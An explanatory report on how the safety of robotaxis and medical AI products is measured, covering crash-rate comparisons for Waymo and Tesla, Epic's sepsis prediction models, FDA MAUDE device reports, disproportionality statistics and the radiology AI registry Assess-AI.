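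By this standard, 22% of the crashes were reportable: 89 involving Waymo, 50 involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies. The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the others had not released their mileage. California collects annual mileage, but only for testing within the state. Of Waymo's 89 crashes, 64 happened in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles.

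Waymo had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. This rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, who covered about 222 billion miles in the same places over the same period. The difference implies a human rate of about 4 crashes per million miles, or about 200 crashes over the distance Waymo drove. The ratio of observed to expected crashes is therefore 64/200, or 0.32. Chance variation in the 64 crashes gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.41, so luck cannot plausibly explain the difference.

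The results varied widely between cities.

| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |

Waymo drove relatively little in Austin, so the figure for that city means little, but the San Francisco figure is harder to dismiss. Waymo's cars may perform less well there, or human drivers there may report fewer of their crashes to the police and so appear safer than they are. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

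### Which differences the study removed

| Difference between the two records | Treatment in the IIHS study |
|---|---|
| Several reports of one crash | Researchers deleted the duplicates |
| Companies report trivial contacts | Researchers excluded them by judgement |
| Crash rates differ by place and year | Human mileage comes from the same places and years |
| Robotaxis often drive empty | No adjustment |
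| Streets, hours and weather differ within a city | Matching by place and year leaves this in |

Excluding minor crashes is the step that depends most on judgement, so it matters how much another judge would disagree. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a written reasonable-person test to the same kind of reports. On a set of crashes restricted as IIHS had restricted its own, the model rated 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for IIHS. If Waymo's driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, from 64 to about 79, its crash rate would still be 60% below the human rate. Waymo's overall advantage would disappear if the IIHS researchers had missed two thirds of its reportable crashes, though in San Francisco missing about a third would be enough.

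Some of the remaining differences bias the comparison against Waymo. Its cars carry expensive sensors, so a light knock can exceed a damage threshold even if the same knock to an ordinary car would not. Many people also fail to report crashes they should, so a reasonable-person test may include some Waymo crashes of a kind that human drivers don't report.

Empty cars lower robotaxis' injury figures, because a car on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside who could be hurt. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, but Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. In a comparison of crash severity, someone was hurt in 28% of all driverless crashes, 44% of those with a passenger aboard and 66% of human crashes. Empty seats therefore explained about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes. They affect IIHS's 68% figure for all reportable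 crashes much less, since an empty car can still damage another car.

### Waymo's own studies

Waymo's researchers had published comparisons before IIHS did. In the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues (2024) compared 7.1 million driverless miles with human benchmarks, adjusting for vehicle type, road type and under-reporting. They later extended the work to 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) compared third-party insurance claims instead, over 25.3 million miles. Jang (2026) reports their results in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a study of how insurers should price robotaxi liability.

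| Study | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes | 55% |
| Kusano and colleagues | 7.1 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% |
| Di Lillo and colleagues | 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | 88% |
| Di Lillo and colleagues | 25.3 million | Bodily-injury claims | 92% |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Police-reportable crashes | 68% |
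| IIHS | About 50 million | Injury crashes | 81% |

Waymo's own estimate for police-reported crashes was less favourable than the outside one, and the two estimates for injuries were almost the same. The studies cover different mileage and use different adjustments, so this is not a strict replication, but the comparison gives no reason to suspect that Waymo biased its analysis in its own favour.

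The insurance results are the most favourable but rest on the fewest events, nine property claims and two injury claims. About 25 injury claims were expected, and chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 71% to 99%. An advantage of the insurance data is that the injured party decides whether to file a claim. When Di Lillo and colleagues repeated the comparison against recent human-driven cars with modern safety features, the reductions fell only slightly, to 86% and 90%, so the age of ordinary cars explains little of Waymo's advantage in claims.

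IIHS is independent of Waymo, but its study relied on Waymo's mileage figures and crash reports. IIHS sorted the crashes itself and used its own human benchmark. Eric Teoh, who led the study, had previously co-written a checklist for such studies with Kusano and others. That cooperation is sensible, but it means the two groups' approaches are not entirely independent. The mileage remains the least checked part, although Waymo would have to have overstated it threefold to produce the whole difference. A 10% overstatement would move the ratio only from 0.32 to about 0.35.

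### Tesla's seventeen narratives

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in late June 2025 and marked the narrative in every crash report as confidential business information. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, no other operator of automated driving systems withheld all its narratives. Tesla argued that it would suffer financial harm if competitors could use the reports to judge its progress. In spring 2026, it refiled the reports with the narratives visible.

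The 17 crashes happened between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a safety monitor in the car. They fall into four groups based on Tesla's accounts of what happened.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla | 8 |
| The Tesla, under software control, touched a fixed or parked object | 6 |
| A remote operator drove the Tesla into an object | 2 |
| A dog ran into the road and touched the car | 1 |

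Before the release, outsiders had only fields such as speed and the object struck, and these could mislead. One entry recorded a collision between a stationary Tesla and a city bus. According to the narrative, the bus sideswiped the Tesla while turning. Another entry, which sounded like the software's worst mistake, recorded a crash with a fixed object at 17 mph. The car had a puncture, and the deflated tyre touched a kerb as the car slowed to pull over.

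The two remote-operator crashes also looked like software failures in the public data. In both, the safety monitor had asked for help and a remote operator took control. One car was then driven up a kerb into a metal fence, and the other into a construction barricade. Better driving software might have avoided the need for help, but the direct cause was Tesla's remote support, so improving only the software's obstacle detection would not have prevented either crash.

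According to Electrek, most of the crashes were not the automated system's fault. The narratives support this only if one excuses the system for the crash involving the dog or for the remote operators' mistakes, since other road users caused no more than eight of the 17. The six contacts with objects, including a chain, a trailer hitch and a wooden pole, do suggest a weakness at close quarters. Readers could now sort the same 17 crashes by cause.

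The companies write the crash narratives themselves. Jang found 26 crashes in which the coded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. A language model classified only seven of them that way from the companies' narratives, even when instructed to go by the contact alone. The form's structured fields are a useful check on the narratives, but they can also be wrong. Tesla first filed one of its July 2025 crashes as property damage only, then added months later that someone had gone to hospital.

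The dispute continued after the release. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained that Tesla still routinely withheld details of crashes involving Full Self-Driving, its supervised driver-assistance product.

### A rate built on guessed miles

Before Tesla released the narratives, commentators had calculated a crash rate for its robotaxis. EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* divides an estimated 800,000 miles by the 14 crashes reported by then and gets one crash per 57,000 miles. Electrek had extrapolated the mileage from Tesla's results for the last quarter of 2025, and Tesla has not confirmed that figure.

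The crash rate is uncertain because it rests on only 14 crashes. If crashes follow a Poisson distribution, a count of 14 is compatible at the 95% level with a true average of 7.7 to 23.5. Over 800,000 miles, that range corresponds to one crash per 34,000 to 105,000 miles. The interval accounts only for chance, not for error in the mileage figure. If the fleet had driven twice as far, the central estimate would be one crash per 114,000 miles, which is outside the interval.

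The size of the excess over human drivers also depends on which human rate one chooses.

| Human benchmark in the EVXL article | Miles per crash | Expected crashes in 800,000 miles | Tesla's 14 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes, US average | 500,000 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Minor collisions, Tesla drivers | 229,000 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| All crashes, including unreported ones | 200,000 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

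The largest multiple is not a like-for-like comparison, because robotaxi operators must report many minor crashes that human drivers would not report to the police. If 22% of Tesla's crashes were police-reportable, the share IIHS found for the industry, Tesla would have had about three such crashes. That is roughly twice the 1.6 expected at the national average rate, but about the same as the 3.2 expected at the human rate implied by IIHS figures for the cities where Waymo operates. Three crashes are too few to show whether Tesla's rate is above or below the national average, because they are compatible with rates from 0.4 to 5.5 times that average. The 22% also comes from years when companies had to report more of their trivial crashes, so the right share for Tesla may be higher.

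Comparing Tesla with Waymo, which reports crashes under the same order, avoids the need for a human benchmark. Jang's pricing study counts 648 Waymo crashes with the automation engaged in four metropolitan areas, against about 116 million driverless miles, or 5.6 crashes per million miles. Tesla's 14 crashes in 800,000 miles come to 17.5 per million, about three times Waymo's rate, though allowing for chance, the ratio could be between 1.7 and 5.3. The comparison should have favoured Tesla, because its cars had safety monitors on board to prevent crashes and much of Waymo's record dates from when the reporting rules were broader. But the cities differ, and the comparison depends on Electrek's mileage figure.

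Jang had to estimate Waymo's mileage too, because the company's totals did not cover the same period as the crash reports. Waymo had disclosed 170.7 million driverless miles through December 2025 and 200 million by February 2026, and Jang interpolated between such figures. Interpolating is much safer than extrapolating, because the true number must lie between two published totals. Jang had no later total to limit the error in Tesla's miles after the end of 2025.

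Even crash counts from the same city are of little use without the miles each fleet drove. According to EVXL, Bloomberg reported about 50 Waymo incidents in Austin, against Tesla's 14. Waymo had about 200 cars there, but fleet size alone doesn't show how far the cars had driven.

Even a company that knows its own mileage can choose a flattering benchmark. Tesla's finance chief reportedly claimed that a car using Full Self-Driving was ten times safer than one with a human driver. The senators' letter, which draws on a Reuters investigation, lists choices that favoured the product:

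- Tesla counted its own crashes with airbag deployments but compared them with national crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a category that includes many milder ones.
- It compared its fairly new cars with the whole US fleet, which is much older.
- It counted a crash only if the system was active within the last five seconds, where the federal order uses 30.
- It relied on data sent automatically by the car, which a severe crash can prevent.

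The first choice could make some cars look much safer than others even if they were equally safe. The letter is a political document, but anyone can check these points against Tesla's published method.

### Comparing crashes when nobody knows the miles

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* examines what kinds of crash driverless cars have rather than how often they crash, so it doesn't need the missing denominator. This allowed Jang to include every company that files reports. Cleaning the data reduced 3,773 filings to 2,450 separate crashes. The comparison with human drivers used only the 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, because national data on human crashes were available only through 2024.

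One part of the analysis uses rear-end crashes in place of mileage. It assumes that cars are hit from behind in proportion to how much they drive, so the number of times a fleet's cars are hit measures its exposure. Dividing the number of times they hit the car ahead by that number gives a relative rate of causing such crashes. The ratio is 1 for human drivers as a whole. For driverless cars it was 0.12, or about 12 crashes into the car ahead for every 100 times they were hit from behind. Without Waymo the ratio was 0.14, but the interval was wide (0 to 0.45) because the other companies had few such crashes.

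Abrupt braking would falsely make a fleet look safer on this measure, because its cars would be hit more often and the ratio would fall. Jang found no sign of abrupt braking in how the cars were moving at impact, but that is only an indirect check.

Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes, between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share depending on the definitions. This does not by itself mean that driverless cars had fewer such crashes per mile, because the share would also fall if they had many more collisions of other kinds.

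Cleaning the data showed that rival companies fill in the same form differently. For a driverless trip, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Selecting "None" for 2021 to 2024 therefore returns 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's, which an analyst might mistake for a sample of the industry. Tows can also mislead, because fleets tow any car that cannot resume driving itself, however light the damage. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. When all tows were counted as a sign of severity, reversing crashes seemed to make up ten times the share they do among human drivers' crashes, but no reversing crashes remained when only the other vehicle's tows were counted.

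### Could the order rank the companies?

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that accurate compliance data can still be invalid for comparison. A crash count may not measure the kind of safety people care about. It lacks an exposure figure, the companies drive in different conditions, and they differ in what their equipment and staff record. Lin and colleagues want evaluators to state their intended claim before deciding what data it requires. California's motor vehicle department similarly describes its reports on how often human drivers took over from test vehicles as records of individual companies, not comparisons between them.

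In May 2026, according to the senators, NHTSA likewise described its order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, not a scorecard. That description is fair, because a single well-described crash can reveal a defect however many miles the fleet has driven. But the order misses defects that cause no crash, such as one that makes a robotaxi stall and block an ambulance.

Much of what Lin and colleagues object to is missing information that companies could supply. The senators asked NHTSA to require mileage, fleet size, road type and operating conditions, as well as reports of blocked emergency vehicles, sudden stops and traffic violations. With miles broken down by setting, an analyst could calculate expected crashes much as hospitals calculate expected deaths:

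**E = Σ (miles in each setting × human crash rate in that setting)**

Driving mostly on busy downtown streets would then no longer by itself make a company look worse than one that kept to quiet suburbs.

IIHS's crash counts show how much mileage data would help. With Cruise's mileage, its 50 police-reportable crashes would have given a crash rate with a 95% range from about 26% below the estimate to 32% above it, precise enough for a useful comparison with Waymo. Zoox's 10 crashes would have left a range from about half the estimate to nearly double, too wide to rank Zoox against a company with a similar rate. Deaths are rarer still, and Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that demonstrating a difference in severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles, which Waymo had only begun to approach by early 2026.

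Even with mileage data, the companies could still fill in the form differently. The conflict between access and independence that Lin and colleagues describe would also remain, because the operator has the best data and the most to gain from a good result. Lin and colleagues suggest outside audits and controlled access to the data. An auditor could compare a sample of vehicle logs with the reported miles and crashes, which would take less work than repeating the whole analysis.

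Federal rules have so far moved toward less reporting. The order issued in April 2025 runs for three years. In May 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve the streamlined data collection for another three years, after a consultation that drew fourteen comments. California, by contrast, has adopted rules that expand safety reporting beyond the old takeover counts, so comparisons between data from before and after the change will need care.

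Commercial secrecy is a weak reason for leaving mileage out, because competing carmakers have already pooled it. As part of a collaboration between government and industry, MITRE (2025) used mileage from several manufacturers to study whether driver-assistance features reduce crashes. Some cars transmitted their mileage, while others had it read at dealer visits. Despite these differences, the results were consistent with earlier research.

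## Medical AI: one product in many hospitals

A medical AI company usually sells its product to hospitals, which run it on their own patients and keep the results. The same product may work well in one hospital and poorly in another, and nobody can tell until someone compares the hospitals' records. A robotaxi company, by contrast, runs its own cars and knows both their crashes and their mileage.

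### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is organ damage from the body's own response to an infection, and early treatment can save the patient's life. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. A hospital can alert its staff when the score passes a chosen threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the model.

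Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites.

Outside researchers, including Wong, Otles and colleagues in 2021, found that the model was poor at telling the two groups apart. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three outside studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and reports an average of 0.65. This average is a poor guide to any particular hospital, because an estimated 99.7% of the variation in the results came from real differences rather than chance. Individual results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse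 than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital could get the accuracy Epic reported, but most apparently did not.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. Version 1 uses the same coefficients everywhere, while each hospital trains version 2 on its own past patients, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

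Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Version 2 triggered the alerts while version 1 ran silently. Version 2 did better at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. This time the outside results roughly agreed with Epic's own, 0.83 to 0.86. To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

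| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

### Why accuracy depends on the hospital

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, yet a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon. The reason is that sepsis was much rarer there. The share of flagged patients who really have the condition, called the positive predictive value, is

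**sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]**

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis that it does not flag. At MetroHealth the model wrongly flagged 4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 12% in Oregon. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, about half of the patients flagged at MetroHealth would have had it.

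The model also did better where more sepsis cases began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues think infections patients arrive with are easier to predict than those that develop during a long and complicated stay. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large academic hospitals, which treat more complicated patients.

The thresholds differed too much for a single national threshold to make sense. With a threshold of 30 everywhere, the model would catch more than 60% of cases at Emory and MetroHealth but fewer at Michigan, where catching 60% required flagging every patient who scored 14 or more. At that threshold, Michigan would have flagged about 19% of visits, compared with about 5% at MetroHealth.

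Each hospital trains version 2 itself, so the four sites were in effect running four related models. An incident record that gave only "version 2" would not identify which one had failed. But local training can't fully explain the differences between sites, because version 1 used the same coefficients everywhere and varied even more across the same four health systems. Differences in patients, working practices and record-keeping must account for much of the variation.

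The choice of cases also affects the results. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis during that time. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases and 54% of Emory's. Excluding them is a fair way to evaluate the model, because it had no data to use, but a hospital deciding how far to rely on the alerts needs the lower figures.

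The model also produces a new score every 15 minutes, and it looks much worse when scores are counted instead of patients. At the same thresholds, only 2% to 4% of the scores that passed the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours. With a 12-hour limit, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the total number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were false.

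Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to check the model on its own patients. A small hospital would struggle to do this alone. With 2,000 visits a year and sepsis in 2% of them, it would have only 40 cases a year. If the model caught 60% of those, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. The four health systems agreed on definitions, analysed their own data separately and pooled only the results, which gave them a larger sample without exchanging patient records.

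### When the alert changes the outcome

An alert is meant to change what doctors do, which can alter the outcome researchers use to judge the model. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if a doctor had ordered a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, and the patient's organ function had worsened by a set amount around the same time. An alert may prompt the doctor to order the culture and the antibiotics.

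Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 20 would have met the definition without any alert. Doctors respond to the alerts by ordering cultures and antibiotics for many of the other 80. If ten of these have worsening organ function for some other reason, the unnecessary orders make them count as sepsis cases, and the share of correct alerts rises from 20% to 30%. But early treatment might also protect eight of the original 20 from organ damage. Those eight would then count as false alarms even though the alerts had helped them, and without the ten extra cases the share would fall to 12%.

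Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels after version 2 arrived, which suggests that the new alerts did not create many extra cases. This does not rule out the problem, because version 1 had already been triggering alerts at all four sites and could have affected the historical rates. The comparison between versions may also favour version 2 a little, because only version 2 was influencing the doctors whose orders helped define the outcome. Testing both versions silently would have avoided this, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

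A model can also score well by relying on signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise after a doctor had begun treatment. To check for this, the researchers repeated the test using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. Version 2's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, so that version does seem to give doctors new information. Neither test can include patients whose sepsis was never treated, because the definition of sepsis they use requires treatment.

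### Device failures in MAUDE

The US collects reports of medical device failures in a national database called the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience, or MAUDE. Federal rules require manufacturers, importers and health-care facilities to report certain events to the FDA. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. The FDA had authorised 950 AI devices by August 2024.

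Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, looked for reports on 823 of these devices and found 943, filed between 2010 and 2023. Two products account for 594 of them, or 63%. One is a bioMérieux instrument that identifies microbes from patient samples, with 319 reports, mostly of misidentified microbes. The other is DarioHealth's blood glucose meter, which works through a phone app and has 275 reports, mainly of wrong readings. The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but this conflicts with the paper's own breakdown, in which the four largest product codes together account for only 82%.

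These two products may have more reports because they have more users or more conscientious manufacturers, so the counts don't show that they are the most dangerous. In some of the DarioHealth reports, the user was at fault, for example for using expired test strips. A platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the right people.

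Many reports lack the details an investigator would need.

| Field | Missing in AI device reports | Missing in device reports generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The 73% is doubtful, since the paper's counts of blank and "no information" entries add up to 65%. Babic and colleagues see these gaps as a particular problem for AI, whose accuracy depends on where it is used and by whom. But nearly two thirds of the reports are about two products, so the percentages may mostly reflect how two companies fill in the form.

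MAUDE's event categories (malfunction, injury and death) are also unreliable. It lists two deaths for AI devices, both among users of the DarioHealth meter, and neither report gives any reason to blame the meter. One "injury" followed a missed diagnosis by HeartFlow, which analyses scans of the heart's arteries, but HeartFlow's investigation found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

Some AI failures do not fit any category. Suppose a model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy. This isn't necessarily a malfunction, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the model gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong. No single patient's report could reveal that error, or the difference between Michigan and MetroHealth, which researchers found only by comparing thousands of patients at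 each. A tool so unhelpful that doctors ignore it may also never lead to a report.

### Comparing reports without a denominator

MAUDE has no figures on how often devices are used, so analysts can't calculate failure rates from it alone. Analysts of drug side effects also lack usage figures, and they use a method called disproportionality analysis. They check whether a particular problem accounts for an unusually large share of one product's reports. If it does, that may be a signal.

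Take an invented product X that helps radiologists read scans, and compare it with similar products.

| Reports | Missed findings | Other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product X | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Other products | 40 | 760 | 800 |

Missed findings make up 20% of the reports on X and 5% of the reports on other products. Dividing one by the other gives the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR:

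**PRR = (12/60) / (40/800) = 4**

If X's reports had the usual mix, about three of the 60 would concern missed findings. Allowing only for chance, the PRR's 95% interval is about 2.2 to 7.2, so an excess this large is unlikely to be luck. X easily meets a long-used rule of thumb, which flags a product if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three reports of the problem and a chi-squared test gives at least 4.

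The PRR still doesn't show that X misses more findings per scan. If X had read 6 million scans and the other products 4 million between them, X would have 2 reports of missed findings per million scans and the others would have 10. X's reported rate would be a fifth of the others', despite its PRR of 4. Missed findings would make up a larger share of X's reports only because its rate of other reports was even further below the others'.

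The ratio also changes for reasons unrelated to how many findings X misses.

| Situation | Missed findings among all reports on X | PRR |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 12 of 60 | 4.0 |
| The same product without a news story that quadrupled reports of missed findings | 3 of 51 | 1.2 |
| A display fault adds 180 reports on X | 12 of 240 | 1.0 |
| Only five people have reported anything about X | 1 of 5 | 4.0 |

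A signal can therefore appear because of publicity or disappear because of a second fault. The display fault makes X a worse product, yet it removes the warning about missed findings. If a manufacturer diligently reports trivial faults, those reports hide the warning in the same way.

Analysts need to choose the comparison group just as carefully. In Babic and colleagues' data, one microbe-identification instrument accounts for 48% of the reports that aren't about DarioHealth's glucose meter, so comparing the meter with all other AI devices would largely mean comparing it with that instrument. Whether wrong readings looked unusually common would then depend on how the analyst classified misidentified microbes. Comparing the meter with other glucose meters makes more sense, if there are enough reports.

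### Small counts

The case with five reports has the same PRR as the original example, but only one of its reports is of a missed finding, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 24. If missed findings make up the usual 5% of reports, a product with five reports has a 23% chance of at least one report of a missed finding, so a PRR of 4 or more would be common among products with few reports.

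An analyst who screens a whole database will find many such cases. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorts MAUDE reports into 27 broad kinds of problem. Checking 823 devices for each kind would take more than 22,000 comparisons, most of them based on few or no reports. The study records only whether anyone has reported each problem for a device. This keeps a company that files many reports from dominating the results, but it discards the counts needed to calculate a PRR.

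Bayesian versions of the method pull small counts toward the average, as shrinkage does for small hospitals. They begin with the number of reports expected if X had the same mix as the whole database. In the example, 52 of all 860 reports concern missed findings, so the expected number for X is E = 60 × 52/860 = 3.6. One common version adds half a report to both the observed number, O, and the expected number:

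**adjusted ratio = (O + ½) / (E + ½)**

| | Observed | Expected | O/E | Adjusted ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 60 reports | 12 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 to 4.9 |
| 1 of 5 reports | 1 | 0.25 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 to 6.2 |

Before the adjustment, the single report looked like the stronger signal. Analysts usually act only if the lower end of the interval is above 1, which rules out the single report. More elaborate versions of the adjustment use the whole database to estimate how much to shrink the ratios, instead of fixing the amount at half a report.

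None of these adjustments corrects for publicity or for a product's other faults, which can distort large counts as badly as small ones. A high ratio is a reason to read the 12 reports. Reading them may show that all 12 describe the same kind of scan, or that seven came from one hospital after a newspaper article.

### The radiologists' registry

The American College of Radiology (ACR) is trying to collect a record of every use, which MAUDE lacks. In November 2024 it launched Assess-AI, which it described as the first quality registry for AI. The registry's purpose is to monitor AI in real clinical settings (ACR, 2024). By 2026 it covered at least a dozen use cases, including detecting bleeding in the skull, blood clots in the lungs and neck fractures (ACR, 2026).

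For each scan, a hospital sends the AI's result, the radiologist's report, the patient's demographic details, and technical data such as the scanner and its settings. Software at the hospital helps remove information that could identify the patient. A language model then reads the report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist found bleeding. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* call this answer "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it. If the answer matches the AI's result, the case is concordant.

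Every month, each hospital can see its own concordance rate for each product and use, next to the national rate, but not the figures of other organisations. When disagreements increase, staff can reopen the cases on their own system, with the scan, the report and the AI's output side by side. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), two of whom work for the ACR, give a hypothetical example in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* of a scanner software upgrade that lowers concordance, which a hospital could discover by sorting its cases by software version.

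The national comparison could mislead small hospitals. The *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (Stjepanovic, 2025) describes a chart that shows the national rate with its 95% confidence interval and marks the hospital's own rate with a star. Such an interval normally shows how precisely the national average is known, not how much an ordinary hospital's rate should vary by chance. Suppose the national rate is 95%, based on 100,000 scans. The interval would extend only 0.14 percentage points either way, and a hospital with 400 scans and average performance would have about a 90% chance of falling outside it. A funnel plot, whose limits depend on each hospital's number of scans, would avoid these false alarms.

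A concordance rate is also hard to interpret for a rare condition. If 2% of head scans show bleeding, a product that never detected any would agree with 98% of the reports. Hospitals need separate figures for missed bleeds and false alarms. Coombs and colleagues point out that a product's positive predictive value is often lower in practice than in the study behind its FDA clearance, because the condition is rarer among the hospital's patients.

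Errors by the language model also matter most for rare conditions. If it misreads 1% of reports in each direction and 2% of scans show bleeding, about a third of the reports it labels positive will actually be negative. An AI product that catches 90% of bleeds would then seem to catch only 62%. The ACR acknowledges that language models make mistakes and says it tests and monitors them. Local review of the disagreements can correct many of these errors, if the corrections are included in the national figures.

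The registry seems to be small so far. Four health systems were participating fully and dozens more were joining when the ACR's chief executive spoke to Radiology Business for *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*. Participation costs $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and imaging locations, plus $500 for organisations new to the ACR's registries. The ACR's 2026 announcement highlights a journal article on the registry's design and infrastructure. It gives no concordance rates or current number of participants, so there is little public evidence yet of what the registry has found.

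### When the radiologist has seen the AI's answer

The radiologist's report is a good check on the AI only if the radiologist reached an independent conclusion, but the radiologist may have seen the AI's result first.

Suppose an AI product misses 10 of every 100 bleeds. A radiologist who examines every scan carefully finds nine of those 10, and the registry records nine disagreements. After a year of relying on the AI, the same radiologist looks less closely at scans the AI has marked as clear and finds only four. The registry now records four disagreements instead of nine, so the product appears to have improved, although five more patients have gone undiagnosed.

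In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of change at two large NHS trusts in the UK. Eight readers, four at each trust, examined chest X-rays alongside an AI product's findings, which they accepted or rejected. Each reader was to judge 180 X-rays in ten sessions over three months. The products did not change during the study. Readers' agreement with the AI stayed level at one trust but rose at the other. The researchers interpret the rise as a sign of growing automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine.

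Agreement may have risen for reasons other than deference. The readers may have learned how to interpret the product's output, or become less strict about what they accepted, since accepting meant agreeing with every finding on the image. The trusts also differed in staffing, with experienced radiographers at one and senior trainee radiologists at the other. The study did not measure whether the AI's findings were correct, so it can't show that deference led to mistakes. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform. Even so, the result raises a problem for a registry based on agreement, because agreement rose at one trust while the AI stayed the same.

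Agreement can also rise for a good reason. If the AI points out a small bleed and the radiologist looks again and confirms it, the patient benefits. A concordance rate can't distinguish this from a radiologist deferring to the AI. The ACR's list of what hospitals send does not include whether the radiologist saw the AI's result before writing the report. Recording that would help, and so would having a second radiologist reread a random sample of scans without seeing either the AI's result or the first report. A sample of 5,000 head scans would contain about 100 bleeds if 2% of patients had one. Rereading that many scans would be a lot of work for one hospital, but fifty hospitals could manage it by rereading 100 each.

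Luis and colleagues also monitored the AI's output directly, which requires no radiologist. From an early set of X-rays, they estimated how often the AI would report each finding in patients of a given age and sex. They then ran a CUSUM on the later X-rays, designed to raise an alarm if the odds of the AI reporting a finding doubled or halved. The few alarms suggested the output was mostly stable. This method would catch a faulty scanner that made the AI report pneumonia too often, but a real outbreak of pneumonia could also set off the alarm. It would miss a product that had always been wrong, because it detects only change. The researchers could report these results for only one trust, because the platform deleted its raw data after 30 days and they extracted the other trust's data too late.

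### What the FDA has asked for

US rules do not require hospitals to monitor radiology AI continuously, according to *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, and the FDA oversees products already on sale mainly through reports like those in MAUDE and studies it orders for particular products. The ACR hopes its registry will eventually lead to legislation.

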